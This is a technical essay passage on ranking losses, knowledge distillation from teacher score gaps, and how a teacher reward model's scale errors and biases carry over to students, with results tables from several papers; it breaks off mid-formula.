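LambdaRank resembles scaled Bradley–Terry, but its weights also depend on position and change as the model re-sorts the documents. The grades still need a numerical scale, and the one in the formula is a convention, much like Nvidia's weights of 1, 2 and 3. It makes the step from 3 to 4 worth eight times as much as the step from 0 to 1. Neither set of weights specifies a size at which a score gap should stop growing.

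Training may no longer maximise NDCG when the pushes are multiplied by hand. Burges describes a check in which researchers move a trained model's parameters slightly in random directions and measure NDCG each time. If NDCG falls in all 459 directions tried, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it.

### What comparisons of the losses found

Before RankNet, several researchers had treated search ranking as ordinal regression. One method, PRank, learns thresholds between the grades along with the scores, and a version of it had outperformed earlier ordinal methods that trained on pairs. Burges and colleagues objected that a search engine needs only the order of the documents, so learning thresholds solves an "unnecessarily hard" problem. The objection is weaker for a reward model if the size of the gaps between its scores matters later.

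Researchers comparing the approaches often changed more than the loss. In 2007, McRank, which predicts each document's grade, ranked documents better than LambdaRank, but McRank used boosted decision trees and LambdaRank used a neural network. When researchers combined LambdaRank with boosted trees, a method known as LambdaMART, they found that the trees explained the difference. An ensemble of LambdaMART models won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking competition.

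Google researchers later ran more controlled tests with the same neural network for every loss. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, reported these NDCG@10 scores:

| Loss | Labels used in training | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise logistic | Relevant or not | 0.457 | 0.638 |
| Pointwise regression | Grades 0–4 | 0.496 | 0.679 |
| Listwise | Apparently grades 0–4 | 0.500 | 0.698 |

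Replacing yes-or-no labels with grades came with a gain of about 0.04 on both datasets, more than the gain from switching to a listwise loss. That change also altered the form of the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grades. Still, the gain is large compared with the one-point changes that strength labels usually produce in reward-model accuracy. One reason may be that NDCG is higher when a model places a grade 4 document above a grade 1 document, while most reward-model benchmarks measure only how often the model picks the preferred response.

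The listwise loss has a less consistent advantage when all the models train on yes-or-no labels. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) found that it scored higher than the pointwise loss on Yahoo's data (0.699 against 0.685) and Istella (0.684 against 0.656) but slightly lower on Web30K (0.458 against 0.463). This comparison favours the listwise model because they chose it for its NDCG and chose the pointwise model for its prediction error.

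### Margin-MSE and the teacher's score gap

By 2020, the most accurate ranking models processed the query and a passage together, which is slow. A small model of this type took 950 milliseconds to score 1,000 passages for one query. Faster designs process the passages in advance. One such design represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers and scores the passage by their dot product. This took 23 milliseconds but gave worse rankings.

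Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020) used slow models as teachers for several faster designs in *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*. Their training data, MS MARCO, consists of real Bing queries and 8.8 million passages. Annotators marked fewer than two relevant passages per query on average and did not mark irrelevant ones. Researchers pick the losing passage in each pair at random from the top 1,000 results of an older search method, so it is sometimes relevant too.

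The teacher first trains on these pairs with the RankNet loss. It then scores both passages in every pair, and the student learns to match the difference:

loss = [(s⁺ − s⁻) − (t⁺ − t⁻)]².

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the student's scores for the passage marked relevant and the other passage, and t⁺ and t⁻ are the teacher's. The loss is called Margin-MSE. MSE stands for "mean squared error", with the mean taken over many training pairs. The "margin", as earlier sections use the term, is the teacher's score gap.

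Suppose the teacher scores two passages 6 and −2, and the student scores them 105 and 99. The teacher's gap is 8 and the student's is 6, so the loss is 4 and training widens the student's gap. If the student's gap were 11, training would narrow it. The loss would be zero if the student's scores were 107 and 99, or 6 and −2. A loss that matched raw scores would instead penalize the student's original scores for being off by 99 and 101 points, even though the student ranked the passages correctly.

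Different architectures often produce scores in different ranges. On average, the teachers gave relevant passages positive scores and irrelevant ones negative scores. A fast design called TK produced negative averages for both, while dot-product models produced high scores for both. Matching the gap lets each student keep its own range, because adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change the loss. But the student still copies the scale of the teacher's scores, so an overconfident teacher gives its student overly wide gaps.

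Margin-MSE also differs from a soft label computed from the same gap, because it trains the student to match differences that barely affect the preference probability. If the teacher's gap is 8 and the student's is 6, the soft-label gradient is only 0.002 in size, because both gaps imply a probability above 99.7%. If the teacher's gap is 2 and the student's is 0, it is 0.38. The Margin-MSE gradient is the same in both cases because the student's gap is too small by 2 each time.

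### How much the score gaps helped

Hofstätter and colleagues compared four ways of training three fast designs, using one teacher and about 49,000 test queries. The table gives NDCG@10.

| Training | ColBERT | Dot product | TK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.417 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| Human labels, weighted by the teacher's gap | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Teacher's raw scores | 0.428 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
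| Teacher's score gaps | 0.431 | 0.388 | 0.398 |

Training the student to copy the teacher's score gaps improved every design by about 0.015 over ordinary training. Most of that gain remained when the student copied raw scores instead, so the difference in score ranges seems to have mattered less than the argument for Margin-MSE implies. Using the gap only as a weight helped less, and it did not help ColBERT at all.

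The gain probably comes from the size of the teacher's score gaps. The teacher put more than 98% of the training pairs in the same order as the human labels, so its order alone would have added little to those labels. The squared-error loss could have helped by itself, since it stops gaps from growing without limit, but the fixed-margin squared error tested in *Skywork-Reward* did slightly worse than plain Bradley–Terry training. That was a different task, and Hofstätter and colleagues didn't test a fixed margin on theirs.

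They also averaged the scores of three teachers built on different language models:

| Student | No teacher | One teacher | Three teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the teacher, 6 layers | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.451 |
| PreTT | 0.418 | 0.439 | 0.447 |
| ColBERT | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.436 |
| TK | 0.384 | 0.398 | 0.399 |
| Dot product, 6 layers | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.391 |
| Dot product, 12 layers | 0.376 | 0.378 | 0.390 |

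Every student did better with the average of three teachers than with a single teacher, though some only slightly. On a second test with 43 queries and more thorough labels, PreTT and TK did worse with the average. Two students did slightly better than the single teacher that trained them, which scored 0.437.

The comparison also mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of using better teachers, because the two added teachers were larger and ranked better than the first. Averaging probably helped, since the combined scores reached an NDCG of 0.460, compared with 0.446 for the best single teacher. But the researchers didn't put the scores on a common scale before averaging them, and the three teachers' gaps had visibly different distributions. If the gaps for one pair are 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6, and two thirds of it comes from the third teacher.

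For the two students that Hofstätter and colleagues examined in detail, learning from a teacher improved results on about 60% of queries and worsened them on about 33%. With three teachers, both the gains and the losses were larger on average. For ColBERT, the average loss on queries that got worse rose from 4.3% to 7.8%.

### When the teacher reverses the human label

The Margin-MSE formula doesn't include the human label. If the teacher scores the unmarked passage higher, the target gap is negative and the student learns the opposite order from the human label. The teacher reversed the order in a few percent of the training pairs, and the gaps in those pairs were small.

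Hofstätter and colleagues read a few dozen of the affected pairs and judged that the teacher was usually right to reverse the order or treat the passages as equal, so they kept these pairs in the training data. Their judgment is plausible because the losing passage is only assumed to be worse, and a randomly chosen passage can be as good as the marked one. However, a few dozen pairs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

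Reversals in preference data are harder to interpret. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, the answer that the human judge had rejected got the higher average score in about a quarter of the pairs. The judge had read both answers, so the disagreement may reflect taste as well as error.

### Copying order and copying probabilities

In a newer comparison, *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher for a smaller language model. The teacher ranks documents by writing out a list of their identifiers, while the student scores up to 100 documents in one step. In the basic version, the student learns only the order of the teacher's list, through a RankNet loss that gives more weight to pairs near the top.

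The teacher also gives each document a probability of ranking first. These probabilities determine the gaps between scores. A document with a 60% chance scores log 2, or about 0.69, higher than one with a 30% chance. A student that matched all the probabilities exactly would therefore match all the gaps.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adding such probabilities. The first matches the teacher's fixed probabilities for which document should come first. The second follows the student's current ranking and, at each position, uses the teacher's probabilities for which of the remaining documents should come next. For example, if the student's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, it ranks A first and gives B a 73% chance of coming next. If the teacher gives B and C equal chances after A, training narrows the gap between the student's scores for B and C.

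The table shows NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for students with eight billion parameters. TREC DL and BEIR test general search, R2MED tests medical search, and BRIGHT tests queries that require reasoning.

| What the student learns from | TREC DL | BEIR | R2MED | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 63.4 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 36.1 |
| Order and first-choice probabilities | 62.0 | 57.2 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
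| Order and next-choice probabilities | 64.3 | 58.0 | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| Next-choice probabilities only | 63.8 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 35.9 |

First-choice probabilities made the ranking worse on three of the four benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that these probabilities don't capture the teacher's preferences beyond its first pick. The loss also weights each document by its probability, so it provides almost no information about how two documents compare if the teacher would never rank either first.

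Next-choice probabilities improved all four results by 0.5 to 0.9 points. On TREC DL and BRIGHT, the improvement appeared with all three random seeds. The gain may not come from strength information alone, because these probabilities also reflect the student's latest mistakes, while the teacher's list stays fixed.

Order alone was a strong baseline here, perhaps because a ranked list of 100 documents already gives some information about how far apart they are. Two documents with 60 others between them probably differ more than neighbours do. The MS MARCO pairs lack this information, which may be why score gaps helped more there.

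### Why order cannot fix absolute scores

In earlier sections, calibration meant that the gap between two scores implies the right preference probability. Search and advertising companies often need what Yan and colleagues call scale calibration, which means that a single score must correspond to an outside quantity, such as the chance that a user clicks on an advert. The price an advertiser pays per click depends on this estimate. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every advert leaves their order unchanged but raises a predicted click rate of 2% to 5.3%.

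No loss that depends only on differences between scores can prevent this. RankNet, Margin-MSE, the listwise loss above and the Bradley–Terry loss all leave the constant undetermined.

In a neural network, the free constant can also drift. Yan and colleagues trained models with the listwise loss on grades from 0 to 4, and the scores ended up hundreds of points from the grades on Web30K and thousands of points away on Istella. When scores are that large, rounding error can obscure the small differences that determine the ranking. In a test on five months of Google advertising data, the listwise loss made the average predicted click rate 99.6% too low compared with the production model, and ranking quality fell by 1.8%. Rescaling the predictions afterwards corrected the average but could not restore the ranking.

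### Calibrated ranking objectives and their cost

Yan and colleagues tested three ways to fix the constant during training. One adds a pointwise loss to the listwise loss. Another gives the model two output layers, one for each loss, and uses only the pointwise output after training. The third, calibrated softmax, adds an imaginary document to every query, with a fixed score of 0 and a label y₀ that the developer chooses. Adding the same number to all the real scores then changes the loss, and the best score for each document is log(average grade / y₀). With y₀ = 1, grades of 4, 2 and 1 correspond to scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

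The next table gives NDCG@10, with the mean squared error of the predicted grades in brackets.

| Training | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise regression | 0.4956 (0.546) | 0.6786 (0.124) |
| Listwise, rescaled afterwards | 0.5002 (0.553) | 0.6978 (0.137) |
| Sum of the two losses | 0.4977 (0.571) | 0.6838 (0.278) |
| Two output layers | 0.5005 (0.541) | 0.6914 (0.149) |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.5010 (0.559) | 0.6990 (0.135) |

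Calibrated softmax did not lower ranking quality, and its error was close to that of the rescaled listwise model. The simple sum lowered NDCG by 0.014 on Istella and had twice the error. On the advertising data, however, the sum improved ranking by 0.9% over the production model without changing the average predicted click rate, and Google deployed it.

Bai and colleagues explain why adding the losses can work poorly. Suppose users click on two documents 50% and 10% of the time. The pointwise logistic loss is lowest when the scores equal the log-odds, 0 and −2.20, a gap of 2.20. The listwise loss is lowest when the exponentials of the scores are proportional to the click rates, which gives a gap of log 5, or 1.61, so no pair of scores minimizes both losses.

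Their solution applies the listwise loss to the predicted click rates, σ(sᵢ), instead of the exponentials of the scores. The predicted rates of 50% and 10% then minimize both losses. On three public datasets, this version had the highest NDCG of the methods they tested, beating the plain listwise loss by 0.006 to 0.010. Its prediction error was lower than the pointwise model's on Yahoo's data and slightly higher on the other two. In a live test on YouTube Search, it increased clicks from search by 0.66% compared with the existing model, and YouTube adopted it.

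The pairwise logistic loss avoids this conflict if clicks on the two documents are independent. When users click on only one document, they choose the first nine times in ten (0.5 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.1), so the pairwise loss is also minimized at a score gap of log 9, or 2.20. A developer could therefore add a pointwise logistic loss to a Bradley–Terry reward model without this conflict. The pointwise loss would require labels for single answers, such as whether each one is acceptable.

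Calibrated losses are harder to use with large text models. *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes that these models use so much memory that only short lists of documents fit into a training step. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) describes several later attempts to combine ranking and calibration, including CLID, which trains a student to copy a teacher's ranking ability with a loss designed to preserve the student's calibration.

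Many systems still calibrate after training. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a text model that learned from several teachers and then needed a separate calibration layer. The layer moved predicted click rates closer to observed ones. It also raised AUROC, which measures how well scores separate clicks from non-clicks, from 0.670 to 0.710. But that gain came from estimating a click probability for each position in the results.

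### DecisionRank's calibration

DecisionRank's students were also better calibrated than their teachers when comparing two documents. Wu and colleagues took pairs of documents with different relevance grades and compared each model's confidence with how often it put the more relevant document first. The student's confidence is σ(|s₁ − s₂|), the Bradley–Terry probability. Both eight-billion-parameter students, one taught by Qwen3.8-27B and the other by Gemma-4-31B, had lower expected calibration error than their teachers on TREC DL and BRIGHT. On BRIGHT, the students' errors were also lower than those of two open models that score documents separately, and comparable to that of Jev, a proprietary model.

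Wu and colleagues credit "ranking supervision alone" for the student's calibration, because no part of the loss targets calibration directly. But the training combined the teacher's order with its next-choice probabilities, which set finite targets for the score gaps. The order alone supplies hard labels, which would tend to make the gaps too wide. Wu and colleagues don't report calibration for a student that learned only the order, so we can't tell from the experiment which part of the training helped.

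How they measured the teachers' confidence may also have widened the difference. For each pair, they used the teacher's probabilities of ranking each document first among all the candidates. If neither document is a likely first choice, the ratio of these tiny probabilities may be a poor guide to which one the teacher would prefer in a direct comparison. The students were also more accurate than their teachers on the same pairs, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

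## What a student inherits from a miscalibrated teacher

A student trained to match a teacher's score gaps also learns their scale, yet the students in DecisionRank were better calibrated than their teachers. What a student inherits depends on the kind of error the teacher makes and on the training target, which may be the teacher's score gaps, soft probabilities computed from those gaps, grades, or only the order of the answers.

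### Four kinds of teacher error

Write g for the true gap between two answers, meaning the gap that gives the right preference probability, and t for the teacher's gap.

| Error | Teacher's gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall scale | t = k · g | Every gap is three times too large |
| Scale that varies by topic | t = k(topic) · g | Gaps are three times too large for code but correct for poems |
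| Bias towards a feature | t = g + b · (difference in the feature) | Longer answers get extra points |
| Random noise | t = g + e | Errors go in both directions and average zero |

Suppose two answers have a true gap of 0.5, so the first wins 62% of the time. A teacher that triples every gap gives them a gap of 1.5, which implies that the first wins 82% of the time. Dividing the teacher's gaps by three corrects this pair and all the others.

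Now suppose the first answer is shorter, and the same teacher's bias toward long answers also takes 2 points off its lead. The gap becomes −0.5, which reverses the order and implies that the first answer wins only 38% of the time. Dividing the gap by three gives −0.17, which implies a 46% win rate. This is closer to the truth, but the order is still wrong.

The teacher's gap is small, however, so a student that copies it learns that the two answers are close. A hard label records only that the second answer won, and training on it keeps widening the student's gap. If training stops when the gap reaches −5, the student gives the better answer a 0.7% chance of winning. Dropping the teacher's gaps therefore removes the scale error but keeps the bias, and it can make the student much more confident than the teacher in the wrong answer.

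A hard label discards the teacher's uncertainty, which matters when better evidence becomes available. Suppose a human judge also compares the two answers and correctly picks the first. Averaging that verdict, a label of 1, with the teacher's soft label of 0.38 gives a target of 0.69, which favours the first answer. Averaging it with a hard label of 0 gives 0.5, which favours neither answer.

### What each training target passes on

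| Teacher error | Copied gaps | Soft probabilities | Grades | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall scale | Remains | Remains | Remains if the cut-offs are fixed | Disappears |
| Scale that varies by topic | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears within each prompt |
| Bias towards a feature | Remains | Remains | Remains where it changes the grade | Remains where it reverses the winner |
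| Random noise | Averages out | Shrinks most gaps | Partly averages out | Reverses close pairs |

Converting a teacher's score gaps into grades removes an overall scale error only if the cut-offs scale with the gaps. If a developer labels every gap above 1 "better", a teacher whose gaps are three times too large will give many slight preferences that label. Giving the top grade to the largest third of gaps avoids this, because tripling every gap doesn't change their order.

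A teacher whose scale varies by topic still orders two answers to the same prompt correctly, but it can change which of two preferences looks stronger. If a coding pair has a true gap of 0.5 and a pair of poems has a true gap of 1, a teacher that triples only the coding gaps outputs 1.5 and 1. A student trained on the teacher's comparisons of preferences across prompts then wrongly learns that the coding preference is stronger.

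A student trained only on which answer the teacher ranks higher, without the scores, can still inherit the teacher's bias. Suppose the shorter answer in each of four pairs is truly better, by 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 points, and the teacher's bias towards longer answers takes 2 points off each lead. The leads become −1.5, −1, 1 and 3, so the teacher wrongly ranks the longer answer higher in the first two pairs. Both mistakes favour length, so the student can learn from them to prefer longer answers.

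Noise behaves differently because it has no consistent direction. Suppose a student sees many similar pairs with the same true gap, and the teacher's error is +2 in half of them and −2 in the other half. If the student can't tell the pairs apart, it learns these preference probabilities:

| True gap | Copied gaps (squared error) | Soft probabilities | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (62%) | 62% | 55% | 50% |
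| 2.2 (90%) | 90% | 77% | 100% |

A student that copies the teacher's score gaps recovers the true gaps here because the errors cancel. Soft probabilities move towards one half because the logistic function flattens large gaps, so an error that widens a gap raises the probability less than an equal error that narrows it lowers the probability. A student given only the order learns how often noise reverses the winner, which is weak evidence of how often people would reverse it. A large student may be able to tell the pairs apart and memorise the noise instead. The method in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), which normalises rewards prompt by prompt, tolerated moderate noise in the rewards, but severe corruption made training less stable and the policy worse.

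Hard labels from a teacher also discard more information about preference strength than hard labels from people. When 62% of human judges prefer one answer, both verdicts appear in the data. A teacher's hard label favors the same answer every time, so even a perfectly calibrated teacher produces a label of 100%. A developer can avoid this by drawing each label at random from the teacher's probability, but the scale error then returns, because labels drawn from the teacher that triples gaps would favor that answer 82% of the time instead of 62%.

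*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits several of these choices into one formula. It trains the policy's implicit reward gap to match η · t, the teacher's gap t multiplied by a scale factor η (eta) that the developer sets. The loss can be the squared difference between these two quantities or a divergence between the probabilities they imply. The divergence has the same gradient as the soft-label loss. Plain direct preference optimization (DPO) is the case in which every teacher gap is infinite, because a hard label discards the size of the gap and treats the preference as certain.

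Setting η to one third would correct for the teacher that triples gaps. In DPO, an answer's score is β times a log-probability ratio, so the ratio that best matches the teacher depends on η/β. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one can therefore also cancel an overall scale error without noticing it. Experiments that tune β this way provide little evidence of the harm from a wrong overall scale.

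### When the teacher also marks the results

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a margin, called an offset, to the DPO loss. In one test, the policy had to learn to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored pairs of reviews written by a small language model, GPT-2 Large, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between the two scores.

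The classifier's scores ran from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. A positive and a negative review therefore differed by 1 to 2 points, giving an offset between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most half a point, giving an offset of −0.69 or lower. The method thus weakened the training signal from close pairs more than it strengthened the signal from clear ones.

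Amini and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and looked for the best trade-offs, meaning runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and closeness to that policy. The offset method produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. Using the raw score difference as the offset, instead of its logarithm, also beat plain DPO, but the policy had to move further to reach the same sentiment. It reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence (a measure of distance between policies) of around 1, compared with a divergence of 0.4 for the logarithm.

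The logarithm also reduces the effect of scale errors. If the classifier tripled all its score differences, every offset would rise by log 3, or about 1.10, and the differences between offsets would stay the same.

A second test used a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO did nearly as well as the offset version.

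These results show that a policy can learn more efficiently from the gaps between a classifier's scores than from their order, but they can't show whether the policy inherits the classifier's mistakes, because the same classifier also scored the policy's writing. If the classifier scored sarcasm as praise, the policy could learn to write sarcastic reviews and its measured reward would still rise. Amini and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can inject a reward function's biases into a model's answers.

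Their third test avoids this circularity. The offsets came from human ratings of summaries on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 judged the results. The offset version beat plain DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five levels of sampling randomness. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

Sun and colleagues deliberately used the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to label the training data and to evaluate the trained policies, treating its scores as the ground truth. It scored several answers to each of 120,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer became the winner and a random one the loser. This is a clean way to compare algorithms. In an early test, the model's scores clearly separated two sets of training prompts, while MT-Bench scores varied too much between runs to distinguish them. But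 the results measure how well an algorithm raises this model's scores, and the model's errors count as correct.

### A length bias created on purpose

An experiment by Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, comes closer to testing inherited bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries, relabelled all the pairs with it and treated its labels as the truth. Then they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the oracle, so the bias came only from the choice of pairs.

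They compared several ways of training a policy on these sets:

- Plain DPO, and IPO, a variant that aims for the same gap in every pair.
- Copying one teacher. A reward model trained on the biased set supplied the gaps, and the policy matched them with a squared-error loss.
- Copying one of five teachers. Each came from a subset with a different share of long winners, from 20% to 80%. In each training batch, the policy matched whichever teacher was already closest to it, and a penalty kept it near the starting policy.

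When longer summaries were preferred half the time or less, training the student to copy the teacher's reward gaps beat both DPO and IPO, and using five teachers generally worked best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, using a single teacher worked best.

The single teacher was trained on the same biased pairs as plain DPO, so it had no extra information about length. Fisch and colleagues attribute its advantage over plain DPO to the finite gaps between a real reward model's scores, which keep the policy from drifting towards extreme probabilities. They also tried seven values of β, from 0.01 to 100, so an error in the overall scale of the teacher's scores would have had little effect.

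The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where one was clearly longer, so a training set in which short summaries usually win teaches the opposite preference. Fisch and colleagues found that policies trained on such sets often matched the teachers that favoured length, even though the set as a whole favoured short summaries. Using several teachers helped because at least one had a bias close to the oracle's. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the bias concerned length. An ensemble built from saved versions of a single reward model brought no gain.

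When no bias was deliberately introduced, copying the teacher's reward gaps made little difference. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the DPO policy beat the starting policy 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the policy trained with one teacher and 65.8% for the policy trained with an ensemble. In a direct comparison, the single-teacher policy and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of the time.

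### Correcting the teacher before copying it

*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the teacher. The model scores an answer by the average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). This score rises with familiar wording as well as with quality, so "pros and cons", for example, scores higher than "cons and pros", though they mean the same.

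To correct this, they also show the teacher all the answers as a multiple-choice question and record the probability that it selects each one. The corrected score is 0.2 times the average log-probability plus 0.8 times the logarithm of the selection probability. If the teacher selects one answer 60% of the time and another 15%, the second term adds 0.8 × log 4, or 1.11, to the gap between their scores.

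A two-billion-parameter Gemma student learned from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, using either the teacher's single ranking of four answers or its probabilities for all 24 possible rankings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by a Llama model. Before this training, the student scored 39.5%.

| What the student learns | Uncorrected teacher | Corrected teacher | Gain from correction (points) |
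|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 40.4% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Probabilities of all rankings | 41.6% | 49.6% | 8.0 |

The correction helped much more than the strength information did. It also helped when the student learned only a ranking, which a change of scale can't affect, so most of the benefit must have come from a better order. Gu and colleagues call the step calibration, but in the terms used here it mainly reduces a bias towards familiar wording. The strength information added 1.2 points with the uncorrected teacher and 3.5 with the corrected one, which suggests that gaps are more useful once the order is better. The correction uses no human labels, so any bias that affects both the teacher's log-probabilities and its multiple-choice answers remains.

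When a computer can check answers, a developer can use the results to correct the teacher's signal. *Uni-OPD* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on mathematics and code by comparing the probabilities that teacher and student give to the student's own answers. The paper reports that this signal can favour a wrong answer if its wording resembles what the teacher usually writes, and can penalise a correct answer that takes an unusual route. The method adjusts the signal so that correct answers score above wrong ones by a margin.

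A four-billion-parameter student trained with the method averaged 48.7% accuracy in mathematics, up from 44.6% with ordinary copying, and 63.2% in coding, up from 59.0%. The teachers scored 46.6% and 60.5%. The method also rebalances the training data, so these gains don't isolate the effect of correcting the teacher.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, correct a teacher's probabilities instead of its order. Their reward model scores edited images from 0 to 25 for how well they preserve whatever the edit should have left alone. The teachers are versions of the model that also see matching close-ups of the original and edited images, and they assign a probability to every score. Before the student copies these probabilities, the method changes them as little as possible until the expected squared error against a reference score falls below a limit. It does so by multiplying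 the probability of each score s by

exp(−λ · ((s − y)/25)²),

where y is the reference score and λ is just large enough to meet the limit.

Suppose the reference score is 20 and the teacher gives scores of 10 and 20 a probability of 50% each. The expected squared error is 0.08. If the method limits this error to 0.04, the probabilities become 25% for 10 and 75% for 20, and the average score rises from 15 to 17.5. The student also doesn't copy the teachers in any training batch where both would pull it away from the reference scores. The correction requires a reference score for every training example, so it can't correct a teacher's predictions on unlabelled data.

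### Fitting a temperature on human labels

The simplest repair for an overall scale error is to divide every teacher gap by one number, called the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out human comparisons. Estimating the temperature precisely takes many labels. If every teacher gap is 1.5 and the true win rate is 62%, the right multiplier is 0.33, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3. The standard error of the estimated multiplier is about 0.14 with 100 human labels and about 0.04 with 1,000.

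A single temperature can't correct a teacher whose scale varies by topic. Suppose all true gaps are 0.5, and the teacher reports 1.5 for coding pairs and 0.5 for poems. With equal numbers of each, the best temperature is about 2.5. It lowers the implied probability for coding from 82% to 65%, close to the correct 62%, but it also lowers the one for poems from the correct 62% to 55%.

A feature bias distorts the temperature too. Suppose the true gaps are still 0.5, but the teacher assigns a gap of 1.5 to half the pairs and, because of length bias, −0.5 to the other half. The best temperature is now about 5 instead of 3. At that temperature, the predicted preference probability rises to 48% for the biased pairs, still on the wrong side of 50%, and falls to 57% for the unbiased pairs. Fitting a single temperature corrects for the bias as if it were overconfidence, which makes the predictions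 for all pairs less certain.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether such repairs carry over to new topics. Thirteen AI judges stated the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight areas that included mathematics, coding and summarisation. The researchers fitted a correction in one area and tested it in another, 1,176 times. They determined which answers were correct with automatic checks such as matching numbers or running code, and used rougher text-overlap rules in two areas.

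The main experiment covered eight small open judges and 448 transfers. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Some corrections used only a temperature, while others, known as Platt scaling, also shifted all the scores up or down.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other area | −0.147 | 13% |
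| Platt scaling from one other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from all the other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labels in the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction fitted on sixteen labels from the new area worked better than any correction fitted elsewhere. So few labels were enough because the original probabilities were so bad. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. The best correction lowered the average to 0.243, so most of the gain came from making the judges less confident.

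Better judges benefit less from a correction fitted in another area. For four newer judges with seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted in another area made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new area improved them.

Reward gaps may be less fragile than these single-answer probabilities. Swapping two answers must reverse the sign of their gap, so Platt scaling's shift term must be zero and only a temperature is left to fit. Afrin and Shihab caution that pairwise preferences, which their experiment doesn't test, need their own calibration targets.

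### New topics without new labels

A developer without labels for a new topic can't be sure of calibrating a teacher there. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical cases that look identical to the developer. The answers on the new topic are right 25% of the time in one case and 75% in the other. Any procedure must return the same probability in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. The change in the judge's accuracy between the old and new topics doesn't reliably predict the harm from a borrowed correction either. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

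Progress therefore requires an assumption about what the topics share. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, assume that the same adjustments would correct the teacher on both old and new prompts. At a random point in a teacher's answer to an old prompt, their method gives a reference model two tokens to choose from, the teacher's and the student's. The reference model picks one and completes the answer, and a trusted checker scores the result. The method uses these scores to correct an adjustable copy of the teacher, and the student learns from that copy on the new prompts.

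They prove that the student then converges to the best policy its design allows. They also construct a case in which matching the uncorrected teacher leaves an error that more data cannot remove, even though the teacher outperforms every possible student. The results are purely theoretical, and the shared adjustment is the kind of assumption that failed in many of Afrin and Shihab's transfers.

Replacing the teacher with a stronger one may not help. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to copy one another's next-token predictions. Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer model the teacher well. They did not study reward models, but a small reward model could hit the same limit.

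### Averaging, capping and removing known biases

Averaging the scores of several teachers reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose four teachers each underestimate a shorter answer's lead over a longer one by 2 points, and also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging halves the random error to 1 but leaves the length bias at 2. Teachers trained on the same comparisons are likely to share their biases, as the ten reward models trained on Anthropic's data probably did. The scores also need a common scale before averaging, or the teacher with the widest score gaps will dominate the average.

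Capping the gaps limits the damage from extreme scores. With a cap of 3, a gap of 15 counts as 3, so the student isn't trained to reproduce the excess. But a cap also erases real differences. If a teacher triples true gaps of 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, both become 3 after capping. A cap also doesn't correct the biased pair in the worked example, because its gap of −0.5 is already within the cap.

For a known bias, a developer can fit the preference probability on human labels as

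σ(a · t + c · difference in length),

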